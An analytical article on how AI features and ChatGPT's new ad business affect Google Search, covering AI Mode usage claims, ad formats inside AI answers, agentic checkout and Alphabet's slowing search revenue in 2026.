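### Advertising in ChatGPT

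Until 2026, when people took shopping questions to ChatGPT instead of Google, Google lost a chance to show them ads, but advertisers could not reach them on ChatGPT. In January, OpenAI announced that it would start showing ads to some American users to help cover the high cost of its technology. The trial passed $100 million in annualized revenue within six weeks of its launch, according to Reuters' *OpenAI's US ad pilot exceeds $100 million in annualized revenue* (2026). In May, OpenAI opened a tool that lets businesses buy ads without going through a salesperson.

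OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) announced that the figure had reached $1 billion by 31 August, with tens of thousands of advertisers. OpenAI also opened the tool that day to buyers in India, Europe, the Middle East and North Africa. Most campaigns use bids per click or bids for a result such as a sale, and smaller firms make up "a material share of the business", according to Axios (2026). These ads are very close to what Google sells. The boiler firm from the earlier example can now bid for clicks on both ChatGPT and Google and compare the cost of winning a customer on each.

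An annualized figure is revenue from a recent short period scaled up to a full year, so $1 billion means about $83 million a month. Google's search business took in that much about every three hours in 2025. OpenAI's annualized ad revenue was less than 0.5% of Google's search revenue that year.

OpenAI told investors to expect $2.5 billion in advertising revenue in 2026, $11 billion in 2027 and $100 billion by 2030, according to a source cited in Axios' *Scoop* (2026). The forecast assumes 2.75 billion weekly users by 2030. Even the 2026 target looks hard to reach. If monthly ad revenue never exceeded $83 million before September, ads brought in at most about $550 million by the end of August. To reach $2.5 billion for the year, OpenAI would then need nearly $500 million in each of the last four months, about six times the August rate.

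OpenAI's 2030 target is also hard to reconcile with an outside estimate. WPP Media, which buys advertising for large companies, projects that advertisers will spend $100 billion worldwide on generative AI ads that year. OpenAI's plan would take all of it, but Axios reports that much of it should go to Google as well as OpenAI. Smaller ad sales by OpenAI would still seriously hurt Google if the money came out of search budgets, though some of it would presumably be new spending.

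### The argument for replacing one's own product

Google had reason to replace its own product before someone else did, because users like the apartment hunter described earlier might turn to a rival's agent. Google seems to have reasoned this way. An internal presentation shown in court said that "the Search landscape is changing", named chatbots as one of the new entry points, and concluded that Google "must introduce new user access points" to keep Search growing.

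Whether the reasoning holds depends on how many people would otherwise leave. Suppose that 100,000 searches by people who want to buy something earn Google 20 cents each on a classic results page and 12 cents each with an AI answer. The classic page earns $20,000 if nobody leaves. If Google switches to AI answers and everybody stays, it earns $12,000. If it keeps the classic page, it earns $15,000 after losing a quarter of the searches to ChatGPT, but only $10,000 after losing half. In this example, switching earns more only if Google would otherwise lose more than 40% of the searches.

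Google doesn't have to treat all searches alike, so the choice is easier than it looks from these figures. It can write answers for searches that chatbots handle well and advertisers have little interest in, and keep more of the old page for searches by people who are buying. Google also loses more than ad revenue when a search goes to ChatGPT. It improves its results by studying what people search for and click on, and it can't learn from a search made on ChatGPT, though OpenAI may. People who get used to asking ChatGPT about history may well use it later when they need to buy a boiler.

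Google's older defense, being the default search engine, doesn't work well against rivals like ChatGPT. About half of all American searches go through the default positions covered by the contracts in the monopoly case, and another 20% come from copies of Chrome that people downloaded themselves. Those positions protect Google from other search engines, but they don't help when someone opens the ChatGPT app instead of a browser.

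The opposing view is that Google faced no emergency. The day after Cue's testimony, Khan (2025) called the market's reaction "overblown" in *Alphabet*, an analyst's note for the investment research firm Morningstar. Search revenue grew by 13% in 2025, which seemed to support this view. Mehta found that no existing rival had taken market share from Google and that chatbots were "not yet close" to replacing search engines. If that view is right, Google could have kept its very profitable search page for longer and let other companies make the expensive mistakes.

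Rising revenue doesn't establish that ChatGPT was never a serious threat, though. Through 2025 ChatGPT could take searches from Google but sold no ads, so firms that wanted to reach people while they were shopping had few alternatives to bidding more for the searches that remained on Google. The cost per click did go up that year. Google had also already put AI Overviews in front of a large share of its users, so the growth may be partly a result of Google's response to ChatGPT.

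On the evidence available, "emergency" was too strong a word in 2025, when chatbots were mainly taking searches that earned little. But the case for acting early was stronger than it looked from revenue alone. ChatGPT users were changing their habits, OpenAI was about to sell ads by the click, and users who leave are expensive to win back. Google could afford to earn less on some searches while its main rival's advertising business was still tiny, but would have found this harder after losing a large part of its shopping queries.

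### Why Google runs both Search and the Gemini app

This argument helps explain why Google competes with ChatGPT through both Search and the Gemini app. People use chatbots for many things that aren't searches, such as drafting a letter or making a picture. If Google offered only Search, they would do all of that in ChatGPT, and they would probably ask their next question about a product there too. The Gemini app lets them do these tasks with Google instead.

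Google could have turned Search into a full chatbot, but that would have put its ad clicks at risk. The Gemini app carried no ads in the spring of 2025, so it could give complete answers without that risk. Sissie Hsiao, who had led the app, told the District Court that if people had to search after using Gemini, "it's a failure of the product". People very rarely clicked the app's small "G" button, which led to a page of ordinary Google results.

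The exception was commercial questions, which Hsiao said Google wanted Gemini to pass on to Search, where it could show ads beside the results. The company also tracked "cannibalization", the number of queries that chatbots took away from Search, and found that the Gemini app was taking few at the time. Hsiao thought this could change as the models improved. A successful Gemini app would then take ad-earning queries away from Search, just as ChatGPT does, but Google would still have the user and could decide later how to earn money from them.

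Google also has to win a place on phones for each product separately. It has signed agreements with Samsung, Motorola and Lenovo to promote the Gemini app. Under the 2025 ruling, Google cannot make its payments for Search depend on whether a phone maker also installs Gemini, and phone makers are free to offer ChatGPT alongside both.

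## AI Mode and the growth in searches

Competition from ChatGPT gave Google a defensive reason to rebuild Search. In public, Google's executives have preferred a positive reason, that AI answers make people search more. If they are right, Google can afford to earn somewhat less on each search because there will be more of them. The evidence is mostly figures that Google chooses and publishes itself, which do not include a regular count of searches.

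### What Google has reported

Google has described the growth as follows, mostly in Pichai's remarks to investors:

| Date | AI Mode | Search as a whole |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | 75 million daily users; queries in the United States doubled in a quarter | Queries growing faster than in the previous quarter |
| February 2026 | Daily queries per American user twice as high as at launch | More use than ever before |
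| April 2026 | "Strong growth" in users and usage | Queries at an all-time high |
| May 2026 | 1 billion monthly users; queries more than doubling every quarter | AI features "the leading reason" for the record |
| July 2026 | More than 1 billion monthly users | Another record, during the World Cup |
| October 2026 | One in five searches use voice, images or documents | Fastest yearly growth in queries for five years |

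A record total is weak evidence of fast growth, since a service that grows by 1% a year sets a record every year. A big event can also produce a record. In July, on the *Q2 2026 earnings call*, Pichai (2026) credited AI with the growth in queries and said in the next sentence that use of Search had peaked during football's World Cup.

The October statement is stronger because it compares growth rates. But Pichai gave neither the rate nor the total, as Abu-Fadel (2026) pointed out in *Alphabet says AI investments push Search query growth to fastest pace*, and he did not say how much of the growth came from AI features. The fastest growth in five years could be 4% or 15%, and the phrase suggests that searches grew at least as fast in 2021 or earlier, before AI Overviews existed. Search revenue grew more slowly that quarter than in the one before, according to Southern (2026) in *Google Search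 Growth Slows Again, AI Mode Is Partly Why*, even though searches were growing faster.

### Daily and monthly users

Google's two user counts for AI Mode don't by themselves show that its daily audience grew. Pichai (2025) reported 75 million daily users, and about seven months later, in May, Google reported 1 billion monthly users. If each monthly user had come on only one day, the average daily audience would have been about 32 million. If they had come on an average of between two and three days each, it would have been about 75 million, the same as the earlier count.

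AI Mode's share of searches very probably grew, because Google said that AI Mode queries had more than doubled every quarter since launch. Four doublings make a sixteenfold rise in a year. But the share started out tiny. Semrush, a company that sells marketing software, found that AI Mode's share of Google search sessions rose from 0.25% in early May 2025 to a little over 1% in early July. If AI Mode had 1% of Google's searches that summer and doubled three times by the following spring, it would have reached about 8%. This is only a rough estimate, since sessions are not the same as searches and "more than doubled" sets no upper limit, but it shows that AI Mode could grow very quickly while most searches still took place outside it.

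AI Overviews reach more people than AI Mode. Pichai said in the May keynote that they have an audience of over 2.5 billion a month (quoted in Digital Applied, 2026). But Google decides which searches get an AI Overview, so people can become users without choosing to.

### Why people might ask more

Google attributes the growth in searches partly to people spending less effort turning their needs into keywords. In a Bloomberg podcast covered in Search Engine Land's *Google's Liz Reid on AI search changes, query shifts, and AI slop*, Liz Reid said that people now "tell you the real problem" and ask more questions because Google can help with more of them. Google's *AI in Search is driving more queries and higher quality clicks* likewise said that people can ask things "they could never ask before".

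Suppose a houseplant develops brown spots a week after its owner moves it next to a radiator. With classic Search, the owner could look up "brown spots houseplant" and read articles that each list ten possible causes, but many people wouldn't bother. In AI Mode, the owner can upload a photo and ask whether the radiator caused the spots. After reading that the cause is dry air, the owner asks how often to water the plant, and then whether it is poisonous to cats. Google receives three queries when it might otherwise have received one or none.

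Some of Google's figures fit this story. AI Mode queries are about three times as long as traditional ones, and Kanchwala reports in *Google's AI Push Is Lifting Search* that Google handles more than 50 billion visual searches a month. The share of AI Mode searches that go beyond typed text also rose, from nearly one in six in February to one in five in October. Pichai mentioned voice and images in February, but the October figure also included documents, so part of the rise may come from a broader category. In May, Mohan's (2026) *How AI Mode is changing the way people search in the U.S* overstated the trend by applying a similar figure to all American searches. The full report published with it, *How people are using AI Mode in the U.S*, applies the figure only to AI Mode.

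Longer questions can also reduce the number of searches. In the pottery class example, one long question and a follow-up replaced about five searches. Total searches rise only if the questions people would not otherwise have asked outnumber the searches that good answers save.

Google's report also shows that people use some of the new queries to create things rather than look them up. It lists creative work first among the top ten topics in AI Mode, with the example of a request for five sarcastic sticky notes asking the writer's partner out on a date. Requests to create images more than tripled in the first months of 2026. Attracting these requests helps Google compete with chatbots, but it doesn't show that people look things up more often.

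### Whether a follow-up is a new search

The houseplant owner asked three questions about one problem. Google says in *What are impressions, position, and clicks?* that someone who asks a follow-up question in AI Mode is "essentially performing a new query". That rule applies to Search Console, which shows site owners how often they appear in results and what people searched for.

Under the rule, even a reply like "yes" can count as a query. In August 2026, Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Search Console Shows AI Mode Queries, Not In Generative AI Reports* reported that a site owner's list of queries included "yes", "yes go on" and "yes, pricing". People had apparently typed these in AI Mode, perhaps after it offered to continue. When the site owner asked about them, John Mueller of Google replied with a link to the rule. Someone who asks about accountants and then types "yes, pricing"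 makes two queries, but on a classic results page they might have made one and read the prices on a firm's website.

Alphabet has not told investors whether its totals follow the same rule, but they probably do, since Google's report on AI Mode also refers to follow-ups as queries. Older counts were also an imperfect measure of people's needs. According to the same help page, Google counts a switch from web results to images as a new query. A misspelled search and its correction also count as two queries.

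Follow-up queries in AI Mode grew by more than 40% a month on average in the United States, according to Google, which multiplies them by about 2.7 each quarter. AI Mode queries overall "more than doubled" each quarter. Unless the total grew much faster than that, follow-ups make up a rising share of it, and some of the growth in searches comes from longer conversations.

Google's total probably excludes the fan-out searches that the software runs. If 5% of questions each added 100 fan-out searches, the total would be about six times as high, and Pichai would probably have described the increase as more than the fastest growth in five years.

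Reid suggested a better measure in the podcast, where she said Google watches whether people come to Search more often. She called this a high bar because people have to decide to "bother to unlock" their phones. A person who types "yes" three times has still come to Google only once, so counting visits would largely remove the problem of follow-ups. But the figures Pichai gives investors are for queries and users.

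### What a fair test would need

Pichai told investors in October 2025 and again in July 2026 that AI Mode was adding "incremental" queries, meaning queries that people would not have made on Google without it. To count them, Google has to estimate how much the same people would have searched without AI Mode.

The best way to measure how many searches AI Mode adds is an experiment with a control group. Google could randomly choose two groups of 1,000 people and give only the first access to AI Mode. If the first group made 10,500 searches in a week, 1,500 of them in AI Mode, and the second made 10,000, AI Mode would have added 500 searches. The other 1,000 AI Mode searches would have replaced classic searches, so counting all 1,500 would overstate AI Mode's effect threefold.

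Choosing the groups at random keeps heavy searchers from being concentrated in the first one. The test should run for months, since people may try a new feature for a week and then drop it, or take a long time to learn what it can do. It should also count searches on all of a person's devices. Google is well placed to run such a test because it decides who sees which version of the page. Pichai (2026), in *Q1 2026 earnings call*, credited AI with record queries, and Mohan called AI features the leading reason, but neither described such a test. Outsiders can't tell whether these claims rest on an experiment or on a comparison of Search before and after AI, which would also include the effects of the World Cup and the spread of smartphones.

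Even a good experiment would not show how many of the 500 extra searches were questions people would never have asked anywhere, and how many would otherwise have gone to ChatGPT. Google benefits from both, but only the first kind supports the claim that AI makes people search more, while the second supports the defensive argument discussed earlier.

### How the design raises AI Mode's usage

Google has also repeatedly made AI Mode easier to reach. According to a timeline in PPC Land (2026), Google added it to Circle to Search on 300 million Android devices in July 2025. Circle to Search lets people search for something on their phone's screen by circling it. In October, Google brought AI Mode to more than 40 additional countries and territories, and in December it tested a direct path from AI Overviews into AI Mode on phones worldwide. Each of these steps would have increased use of AI Mode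 even if people liked it no more than before.

The May redesign made that path a standard part of Search. Google announced the redesign on the same day it announced AI Mode's first billion monthly users, so the redesign can't explain that figure. But it makes later figures harder to interpret. If one in twenty of the 2.5 billion people who see AI Overviews typed one follow-up a month and had not used AI Mode before, AI Mode would gain 125 million monthly users.

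Many people who continue a search in AI Mode would previously have typed a second search into the ordinary box. In that case, AI Mode gains a query, classic search loses one and the total stays the same, so AI Mode's growth is poor evidence that total searches have grown.

The figure for total queries avoids this problem, and its timing supports Google's case. Total queries grew at their fastest rate in five years in July to September 2026, the first full quarter after the redesign. The redesign may have led people to bring Google more questions. It may also have led them to send more follow-ups to each question, since they can reply in a box under the answer. Either change would raise the total. The World Cup, which ended on 19 July, may also have contributed a little.

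### What outsiders have measured

Nobody outside Google can see its full records, so independent researchers again rely on clickstream panels. The most regular reports come from Datos, a data company owned by Semrush, and SparkToro, an audience research firm. Their report for the last quarter of 2025 used records from tens of millions of desktop users in the United States, the European Union and the United Kingdom, according to PPC Land (2026).

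Datos and SparkToro found that the number of Google searches per American desktop user fell by nearly 20% in a year, as MarTech reported in *Google searches per U.S. user down nearly 20%*. This seems to contradict Google. Google was not losing users, and Datos and SparkToro thought the most likely reason for the fall was that AI answers and other instant results gave people what they needed without another search. The answers seemed to be ending searches more often than they prompted new ones. Similarly, Semrush's early study found that in mid-2025 AI Mode users typically made two or three queries in about one session a day, with fewer queries per session than in ordinary Google Search. Google has since reported a large rise in follow-ups.

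Google's total could still have grown. Anicca's *The State of Search in 2025* puts mobile at two-thirds of all Google searches, and the Datos panel covers only desktops. If 33 of every 100 searches were on desktops and 67 on phones, a 20% fall on desktops would remove about seven. Phone searches would have to rise by about 10% to keep the total level, and by about 25% to make it grow by 10%. That would be a large rise, but photo and voice searches are easier on a phone, and Google says both are growing quickly. The Datos figure is also an average per American user, while Google's is a worldwide total, which can rise because more people use Search.

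Google and the panel may also count conversations differently. A reply typed into an open AI Mode conversation, such as "yes, pricing", may not appear as a new page in browsing records. If so, the panel would miss a reply that Google counts as a query.

Google's claim about total searches is probably true, partly because Alphabet could face lawsuits if it misled investors. The claim that AI makes a typical person search more is much weaker. Americans were among the first to get AI Overviews and AI Mode, and they searched less on desktops, where outsiders can check.

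Other results from the same panel match what Google says about how people search. Tubefilter (2026) reports that queries of six to nine words were growing faster than those of any other length. Informational searches, which people make to learn something rather than to buy a product or reach a particular site, rose from 59.69% of American searches to 65.12% in the year to the second quarter of 2026, according to Search Engine Journal. The European share rose by a similar amount. That fits Reid's account of people bringing real questions to Google, but the share of informational searches can rise while their number falls. If someone's searches dropped from 100 to 80 while the informational share rose from 60% to 65%, their informational searches would fall from 60 to 52.

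The panel also shows little sign of a mass move to chatbots on desktops. AI tools accounted for 0.77% of American desktop activity in late 2025, against roughly 10% for traditional search engines. In March 2026, Datos and SparkToro also counted searches on sites such as Amazon and YouTube. By this broader measure, Google had lost share, mainly to Amazon, Bing, Google's own YouTube and a group of smaller sites (PPC Land, 2026). ChatGPT's share shrank slightly even though people used it more, which is possible only if total searches across all these sites grew. People may well be searching more, but doing some of the extra searching on other sites.

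Pichai said in October that the growth in Google searches included commercial queries, but did not say how much of it they accounted for. The rise that Datos measured was in informational searches, which few advertisers want.

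## Advertising inside AI answers

Google therefore has to attract advertisers to questions they have mostly ignored. On Alphabet's *2025 Q3 Earnings Call* (2025), an analyst from Barclays said about 20% of Google's searches were commercial. Philipp Schindler, Google's chief business officer, saw an opportunity in queries that are "not fully commercial" but relate to something an advertiser could sell.

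Google's *About ads and AI Overviews* gives the example of someone who asks why their pool is green and how to clean it. Few shops would think to bid on that question, but if the AI Overview suggests vacuuming the pool, Google can show ads for pool vacuum cleaners.

### Matching ads to questions nobody bid on

Choosing searches in advance, as the boiler firm did with "replacement boiler", works when many people type the same few words. It works badly for the longer queries in AI Mode, because people rarely phrase a problem the same way. Google's solution is to have its software do most of the choosing for advertisers.

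With "broad match", an advertiser supplies keywords, and Google also shows the ad on searches with a related meaning. With keywordless matching, Google works out suitable searches from the advertiser's website and product data. AI Max, an option for search campaigns, combines the two. Google tells advertisers that AI Max can also rewrite an ad's headline and description and choose which page of the site a click leads to. A shop using AI Max that bid only on "pool vacuum" could therefore appear under the question about green water, with a headline rewritten by AI Max.

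Schindler said that AI Max had "unlocked billions of net new queries" in the third quarter of 2025. The advertisers had not reached these searches before, but people may have been making them on Google for years. Matching ads to more searches can still raise Google's income, because it fills empty ad slots and brings more bidders into each auction, which tends to push up the price of a click.

The benefit to advertisers is less certain. Schindler reported that the travel site Kayak increased the value of its sales from ads by 12% in early tests of AI Max. But Rijo cites Smarter Ecommerce's analysis of more than 250 retail campaigns, in which AI Max brought in 35% less in sales per advertising dollar than older kinds of matching. A shop that had been getting $4 of sales for each dollar would get $2.60 from the searches AI Max added. Both results can be true, because extra sales at a lower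 return still raise the total.

Advertisers can't easily check how much of this comes from AI answers. They can't buy ads only in AI Overviews or opt out of appearing there, and Google combines the clicks with those on other ads at the top of the page in its reports. Marvin, Google's liaison with advertisers, confirmed to Search Engine Land that the same reporting applies to AI Mode. Marvin also said that campaigns with broad match qualify for both AI Overviews and AI Mode, so advertisers don't have to use AI Max, although Rijo lists it as one of two ways to qualify.

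### Ads around and inside AI Overviews

An AI Overview appears on an ordinary results page, so Google can still sell ads around it. Ads can run above or below the overview in every market that has the feature, more than 200 in total. Google picks them in the usual auction and charges per click.

Ads can also run inside the overview, but the conditions are stricter. Google's software has to detect an interest in buying, and the ad has to win the auction and suit both the query and the text of the overview. Google runs these ads only in English, in the United States and eleven other countries. It excludes sensitive subjects such as healthcare, gambling, politics and finance. Excluding finance may be expensive, because financial firms were among the largest contributors to the growth in search revenue in the third quarter of 2025.

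Google rarely used these places at first. Adthena, a platform that monitors search ads, saw its first examples on 24 November 2025 and found 13 in 25,000 results pages, according to PPC Land's *Google quietly expands AI Overview ads to 11 countries without fanfare*.

### Ads and offers in AI Mode

AI Mode has no ordinary results page around the answer, so ads have to appear below the answer or inside it. When Google (2025) announced the first tests of these ads, it gave the example of someone who asks how to build a website for a small business with limited resources. AI Mode replies with a step-by-step guide, and an ad for a website builder may appear as a next step.

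The day after it announced the redesign of Search, Google presented more ambitious ad formats in *A new generation of ads for the AI era of Search* (2026). A "Highlighted Answer" is a paid entry in a list of recommendations, such as the list a traveler gets when asking for the best language apps. A "Conversational Discovery ad" is tailored by the Gemini model to one person's question, such as how to make a house smell like a spa without much upkeep. Google did not announce a new way of charging for either format, so advertisers presumably pay per click.

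Direct Offers are discounts for people who seem ready to buy. *New tech and tools for retailers to succeed* (Srinivasan, 2026) gives the example of a shopper who wants a stylish, easily cleaned rug for a busy dining room. A retailer enters an offer such as 20% off in its campaign settings, and Google's software determines when to show it, labeled "Sponsored deal". Retailers in the pilot pay per click, according to CEW UK's *Google pilots AI-powered 'Direct Offers' for retailers*. They therefore bear the cost of both the click and the discount, and gain only if the offer wins over people who would otherwise have bought elsewhere or not at all.

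The newest format, multi-turn ads, lets Google show ads after follow-up questions. *Google AI Mode is getting more ads* (Sood, 2026) gives the example of someone who asks AI Mode about laptops, then asks it to narrow the list to models under $1,000, and may see ads with both answers. The Keyword's *Google expands ad placements in AI Mode results* reports that Google has told advertisers its system will read the whole conversation, including the generated answers. The context matters because follow-ups are often useless on their own. No firm would bid on "yes, pricing" alone, but after three questions about accountants, it is a good sign that somebody wants to hire one. Reid told NPR that people reveal in conversation when they have "shifted from researching into buying", which allows Google to show better ads.

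The main tests and launches were:

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 21 May 2025 | Ads inside AI Overviews reach computers in the United States; Google announces tests in AI Mode |
| 13 November 2025 | Google introduces purchases by an agent |
| 19 December 2025 | Ads inside AI Overviews reach eleven more countries |
| 11 January 2026 | Google announces Direct Offers |
| 11 February 2026 | Google formally introduces shopping ads in AI Mode; checkout inside AI Mode begins with Etsy and Wayfair |
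| 20 May 2026 | Google announces Highlighted Answers and Conversational Discovery ads as tests |
| 15 October 2026 | Universal Cart, a shopping cart shared by several stores, starts in the United States |
| 28 October 2026 | Google announces AI Mode ads in ten more countries and multi-turn ads in the United States |

The ten countries in the October announcement are Australia, Canada, India, Kenya, Malaysia, New Zealand, Nigeria, Pakistan, the Philippines and Singapore. All ten already had ads inside AI Overviews. Google plans to add Brazil, Mexico and the United Kingdom before the end of 2026, according to *Google Expands Ads In AI Mode In More Countries* (Schwartz, 2026).

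### Purchases inside Google and by agents

Google has two ways to complete a purchase for a shopper. In the first, which it calls agentic checkout, an agent buys the product on the shop's website at the shopper's direction. PPC Land's *Google launches protocol for AI agents to shop across platforms* dates this to November 2025. In the second, the shopper presses a "Buy" button in AI Mode or the Gemini app and pays there with Google Pay. Google and the shop exchange details such as stock, delivery address and payment in a common format called the Universal Commerce Protocol. Search Engine Roundtable's *Google AI Mode Launches UCP-Powered Checkout* (2026) reported the first such purchases in February.

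Universal Cart extends this to several stores. Nike, Sephora, Target and Walmart joined at launch, and shoppers can pay in the cart or on the store's own site (Southern, 2026, *Google's Universal Cart Is Live*). By November, Google had also added "Add to cart" and "Buy now" buttons to product panels in ordinary Search. Rijo (2026), in *Google Search product panels gain Add to cart and Buy now buttons*, found a discount code there that cut the price of a case from $70 to $59.50, and noted that shops can't see the carts people save.

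The shopper pays the shop's price, and the shop remains the legal seller. What the shop pays Google is much less clear. Search Engine Journal pointed out that Google's January announcement of the checkout gave no fee structure, and the terms for merchants were still undisclosed when the cart launched, according to *Google's Universal Cart reaches US Search and Gemini, but not YouTube* (Rijo, 2026).

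Hospitality Today's *Placement, not commission* argues that Google doesn't need a share of each sale. When an agent narrows a thousand options to three, being one of the three is worth more than processing the payment, and Google can charge for that placement. Google's plan to combine checkout with Direct Offers, described in *How we're helping retailers thrive with new Universal Commerce Protocol features*, fits this view, since a shop pays when a customer clicks its offer and the customer can then buy immediately.

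Shops have a reason to hesitate about letting customers buy on Google. Search Engine Journal gives the example of a shop that spends $30 on advertising to win a customer who buys a $50 product. That can make sense if the customer adds other items or comes back, but both may be less likely when the purchase happens on Google. Google assures merchants that they keep their customer data, and it plans to let shoppers agree to marketing messages during checkout. Webster (2026), in *Google's Next Big Bet Is a Business It's Never Won*, doubts the larger plan because it relies on a business model Google has never succeeded with to make up for lower earnings per search.

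### One pair of running shoes

Suppose a runner with flat feet wants shoes for a first half marathon and can spend $130. The prices and clicks here are invented.

With classic results pages, the runner searches for "running shoes flat feet", then for reviews, then for the price of a particular model. Each page has a row of product ads with photos. The runner clicks four ads in all, at $1 a click, so Google earns $4 whether or not the runner buys anything. If one click in twenty leads to a sale, shops pay Google an average of $20 for each pair they sell through these ads.

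In AI Mode, the runner describes their feet, race and budget in one question. The answer recommends five pairs, including one paid entry, and a shop offers 15% off another. The runner asks which pair suits wide feet, gets a second answer with another ad, and clicks on only one ad in the conversation. A shop might bid $2 for this click instead of $1 because it knows much more about what the runner wants. Google still earns half as much as before. To earn the same amount, it needs a second click at $2 or one click at $4.

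Now suppose the runner has settled on a pair and tells an agent to buy it if the price drops to $110. Two weeks later the price drops and the agent buys the pair, without anyone seeing an ad. Google keeps the $2 it earned while the runner was choosing. If the runner had also let the agent choose the pair, Google would have earned nothing from clicks. It could charge the shop a commission instead, but it would need about 18% of the price to collect the old $20 per sale. The shop would be no worse off on average, though it would probably object more to an 18% fee on every sale than to a dollar a click.

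### Why AI Mode earns less than AI Overviews

In October 2025, Schindler told investors that AI Overviews earned money "at approximately the same rate" as Search without them. Dan Taylor of Google told The Media Leader that this included ad click rates. Schindler made no such claim for AI Mode, where Google was only testing ads and it was "too early to tell". A year later, Google said lower earnings from AI Mode were one reason search revenue was growing more slowly.

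Searches with AI Overviews probably earned about as much as before because most of the old page was still there. Adthena's count, made a month after Schindler's statement, suggests that ads inside the overviews were too rare to bring in much money, so the income must have come mainly from the ads above and below. Google also decides which searches get an overview, and if it favors those that never earned much, it can keep their income steady without much difficulty.

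Parity on average could therefore hide a loss on shopping searches. When a JP Morgan analyst asked on the same call about clicks per query and prices in the AI formats, Schindler instead described growth in clicks and prices across the whole business. The parity claim also leaves out the extra cost of generating the AI answers.

There is better evidence that AI Overviews increase the number of searches. From September 2024 to April 2025, Google compared users who saw them with users who did not. In large markets such as the United States and India, users who saw them made over 10% more searches of the kinds that trigger an overview. If each extra search earned as much as the others, AI Overviews would have raised income from such searches by about a tenth.

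AI Mode lacks the protection of the old page and, as in the runner's case, has fewer places for ads. People also tend to use it earlier, while they are still working out what they need. Marketers call these upper-funnel queries and pay less for them because many of the people who ask will never buy. According to Sood, AI Mode had no ads outside the United States until the October expansion, so a search in India or Canada that moved there from a classic results page earned no ad income.

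Google has also been cautious. Schindler said it would "test and learn" before going further, and nearly nine months passed between the first tests in AI Mode and the formal introduction of shopping ads. People who ignore a bad ad beside a list of links may still trust the links, but a bad ad inside a recommendation may make them stop trusting the recommendation and try a rival's chatbot, though ChatGPT now has ads as well.

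Some of this gap should close as Google shows ads in more countries and in follow-up answers. But people will still see fewer results pages, because AI Mode is meant to save them those extra searches.

### Labels and paid influence

Carolina Milanesi, the analyst who worried that people would have less control over their choices, gave NPR the example of asking an agent to find a pair of Jordans. The buyer can't be sure whether the agent picked the best shop or one that paid to appear. Sarah Roberts, who directs a center for internet research at UCLA, added that Google's ranking was already "inscrutable to end users" and that AI would make it even harder to understand.

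Google's main safeguard is to label every ad in an AI answer "Sponsored". It also tells merchants that adopting its checkout does not affect how it ranks their products. But *Ads in AI Mode*, a Google sales page, promises advertisers formats that are "directly integrated (while clearly labeled)", and the better an ad blends into an answer, the more readers depend on the label to recognize it.

The new formats make this harder because Google's model writes part of the ad. Highlighted Answers and Conversational Discovery ads include what Google calls an "independent AI explainer", in which Gemini assesses the product. Google says this builds trust, but it earns money when someone clicks on the ad, so it has a financial interest in a favorable assessment. In a related format for ordinary Search, Gemini explains why a product such as an espresso machine may be the right choice for the shopper.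 Google doesn't mention whether Gemini also explains the product's drawbacks.

Labeling an ad also doesn't address how advertising could influence the answer around it. Google matches ads to the text of its own answers, so advice to vacuum the pool creates an opportunity to advertise a product, while advice to wait a few days does not. This gives Google an incentive to favor answers that mention products, whether or not Google acts on it.

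Google reports that people click on sponsored and unpaid product listings in AI Mode at similar rates, and presents this as good news. The ads may well be as useful as the other listings, but the rates would also be similar if many people did not notice the sponsored label. Schwartz doubted that the result would hold for text links, which are less eye-catching than product pictures. Google also cites an Ipsos survey it commissioned, in which 75% of people reported faster, more confident decisions with AI Mode. All 13,189 respondents were online shoppers who already used Google's AI features for shopping. People can also feel confident about a choice without knowing that a shop paid to influence it.

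Labels help least in Milanesi's example, in which a shopper tells an agent to find and buy the shoes. Someone reading a list can see which entry is sponsored and skip it, but this shopper may never see the list.

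## October 2026: more searches, slower revenue growth

On 28 October 2026, Alphabet reported its results for July to September, the first full quarter after the redesign of Search. The number of searches grew at its fastest rate in five years, but growth in search revenue slowed to 12%. The next day, Alphabet's market value fell by nearly $500 billion.

### Search revenue by quarter

| Quarter | Search revenue | Growth on a year earlier |
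|---|---|---|
| October to December 2025 | about $63.1 billion | 17% |
| January to March 2026 | $60.4 billion | 19% |
| April to June 2026 | $63.27 billion | 17% |
| July to September 2026 | $63.35 billion | 12% |

The first two growth rates come from Alphabet's *2025 Q4 Earnings Call* (2026) and *2026 Q1 Earnings Call* (2026). The revenue figure for late 2025 is that year's total minus the other three quarters. Press reports differ slightly on the latest quarter. Slashdot's *Google Struggling to Make AI Mode Searches Pay* (2026) gives $63.25 billion, while Xinhua's *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income* (2026) gives $63.35 billion, which matches Alphabet's own release.

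Growth fell from 17% to 12% partly because the comparison was harder. *Google Search Revenue Growth Eases After A Year Of Acceleration* (Southern, 2026) reports that the spring's slip to 17% was the first easing after four quarters of acceleration. Search revenue growth was therefore already accelerating in the summer of 2025, the quarter Alphabet compared the new result with.

But revenue also stalled between the spring and summer of 2026, rising by only $80 million, or 0.1%. The growth rates imply that it rose by nearly 5% between the same quarters of 2025, from about $54.1 billion to $56.6 billion. If revenue had kept growing at 17% year over year, Google would have taken in about $66.2 billion in the summer of 2026, $2.8 billion more than it did.

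### Fewer new clicks at steadily rising prices

Alphabet left its click figures out of the release and put them in Form 10-Q, its quarterly filing. Multiplied together, the 8% rise in paid clicks and the 4% rise in cost per click account for the growth in revenue:

**1.08 × 1.04 ≈ 1.12**

The click count, like the revenue, includes Gmail, Maps and Play, so clicks on search ads alone could have grown faster or slower. For instance, if those three products supplied a tenth of the clicks and their clicks grew by 20%, clicks on search ads would have risen by only 6.7%.

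The same filing shows that the slowdown came from paid clicks. Rijo reports that they rose 11% over the first nine months of 2026 but only 8% in the third quarter. If each quarter had about the same number of clicks, growth in the first half must have averaged about 12.5%. Cost per click rose 4% in both the nine months and the third quarter.

Searches grew faster even as revenue growth slowed. Nobody outside Google can calculate how revenue per query changed, but it fell only if searches grew by more than 12%. Paid clicks, however, did not keep up with the faster growth in searches. Unless the cause lies in Gmail, Maps or Play, Google was getting fewer additional paid clicks for each additional search than it had earlier in the year.

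### The causes Google named

Schindler told investors that the slowdown came from exchange rates, changes in advertisers' spending and AI Mode. AI Mode queries were growing quickly but earned less than classic ones. Schindler did not say how much less, according to TechSpot's *Alphabet shares plunge over 10% as Google's AI search struggles* (2026).

Alphabet reports in dollars, so its sales in other currencies are worth more when the dollar is weak. In the first quarter, this added three percentage points to the growth of Alphabet's total revenue. In the second, Alphabet (2026) reported growth of 24%, or 23% without the currency effect. If Search benefited to the same extent, its revenue would have grown by about 16% in both quarters at constant exchange rates. Exchange rates, rather than AI, may therefore explain why Search's reported growth slowed from 19% to 17% in the spring.

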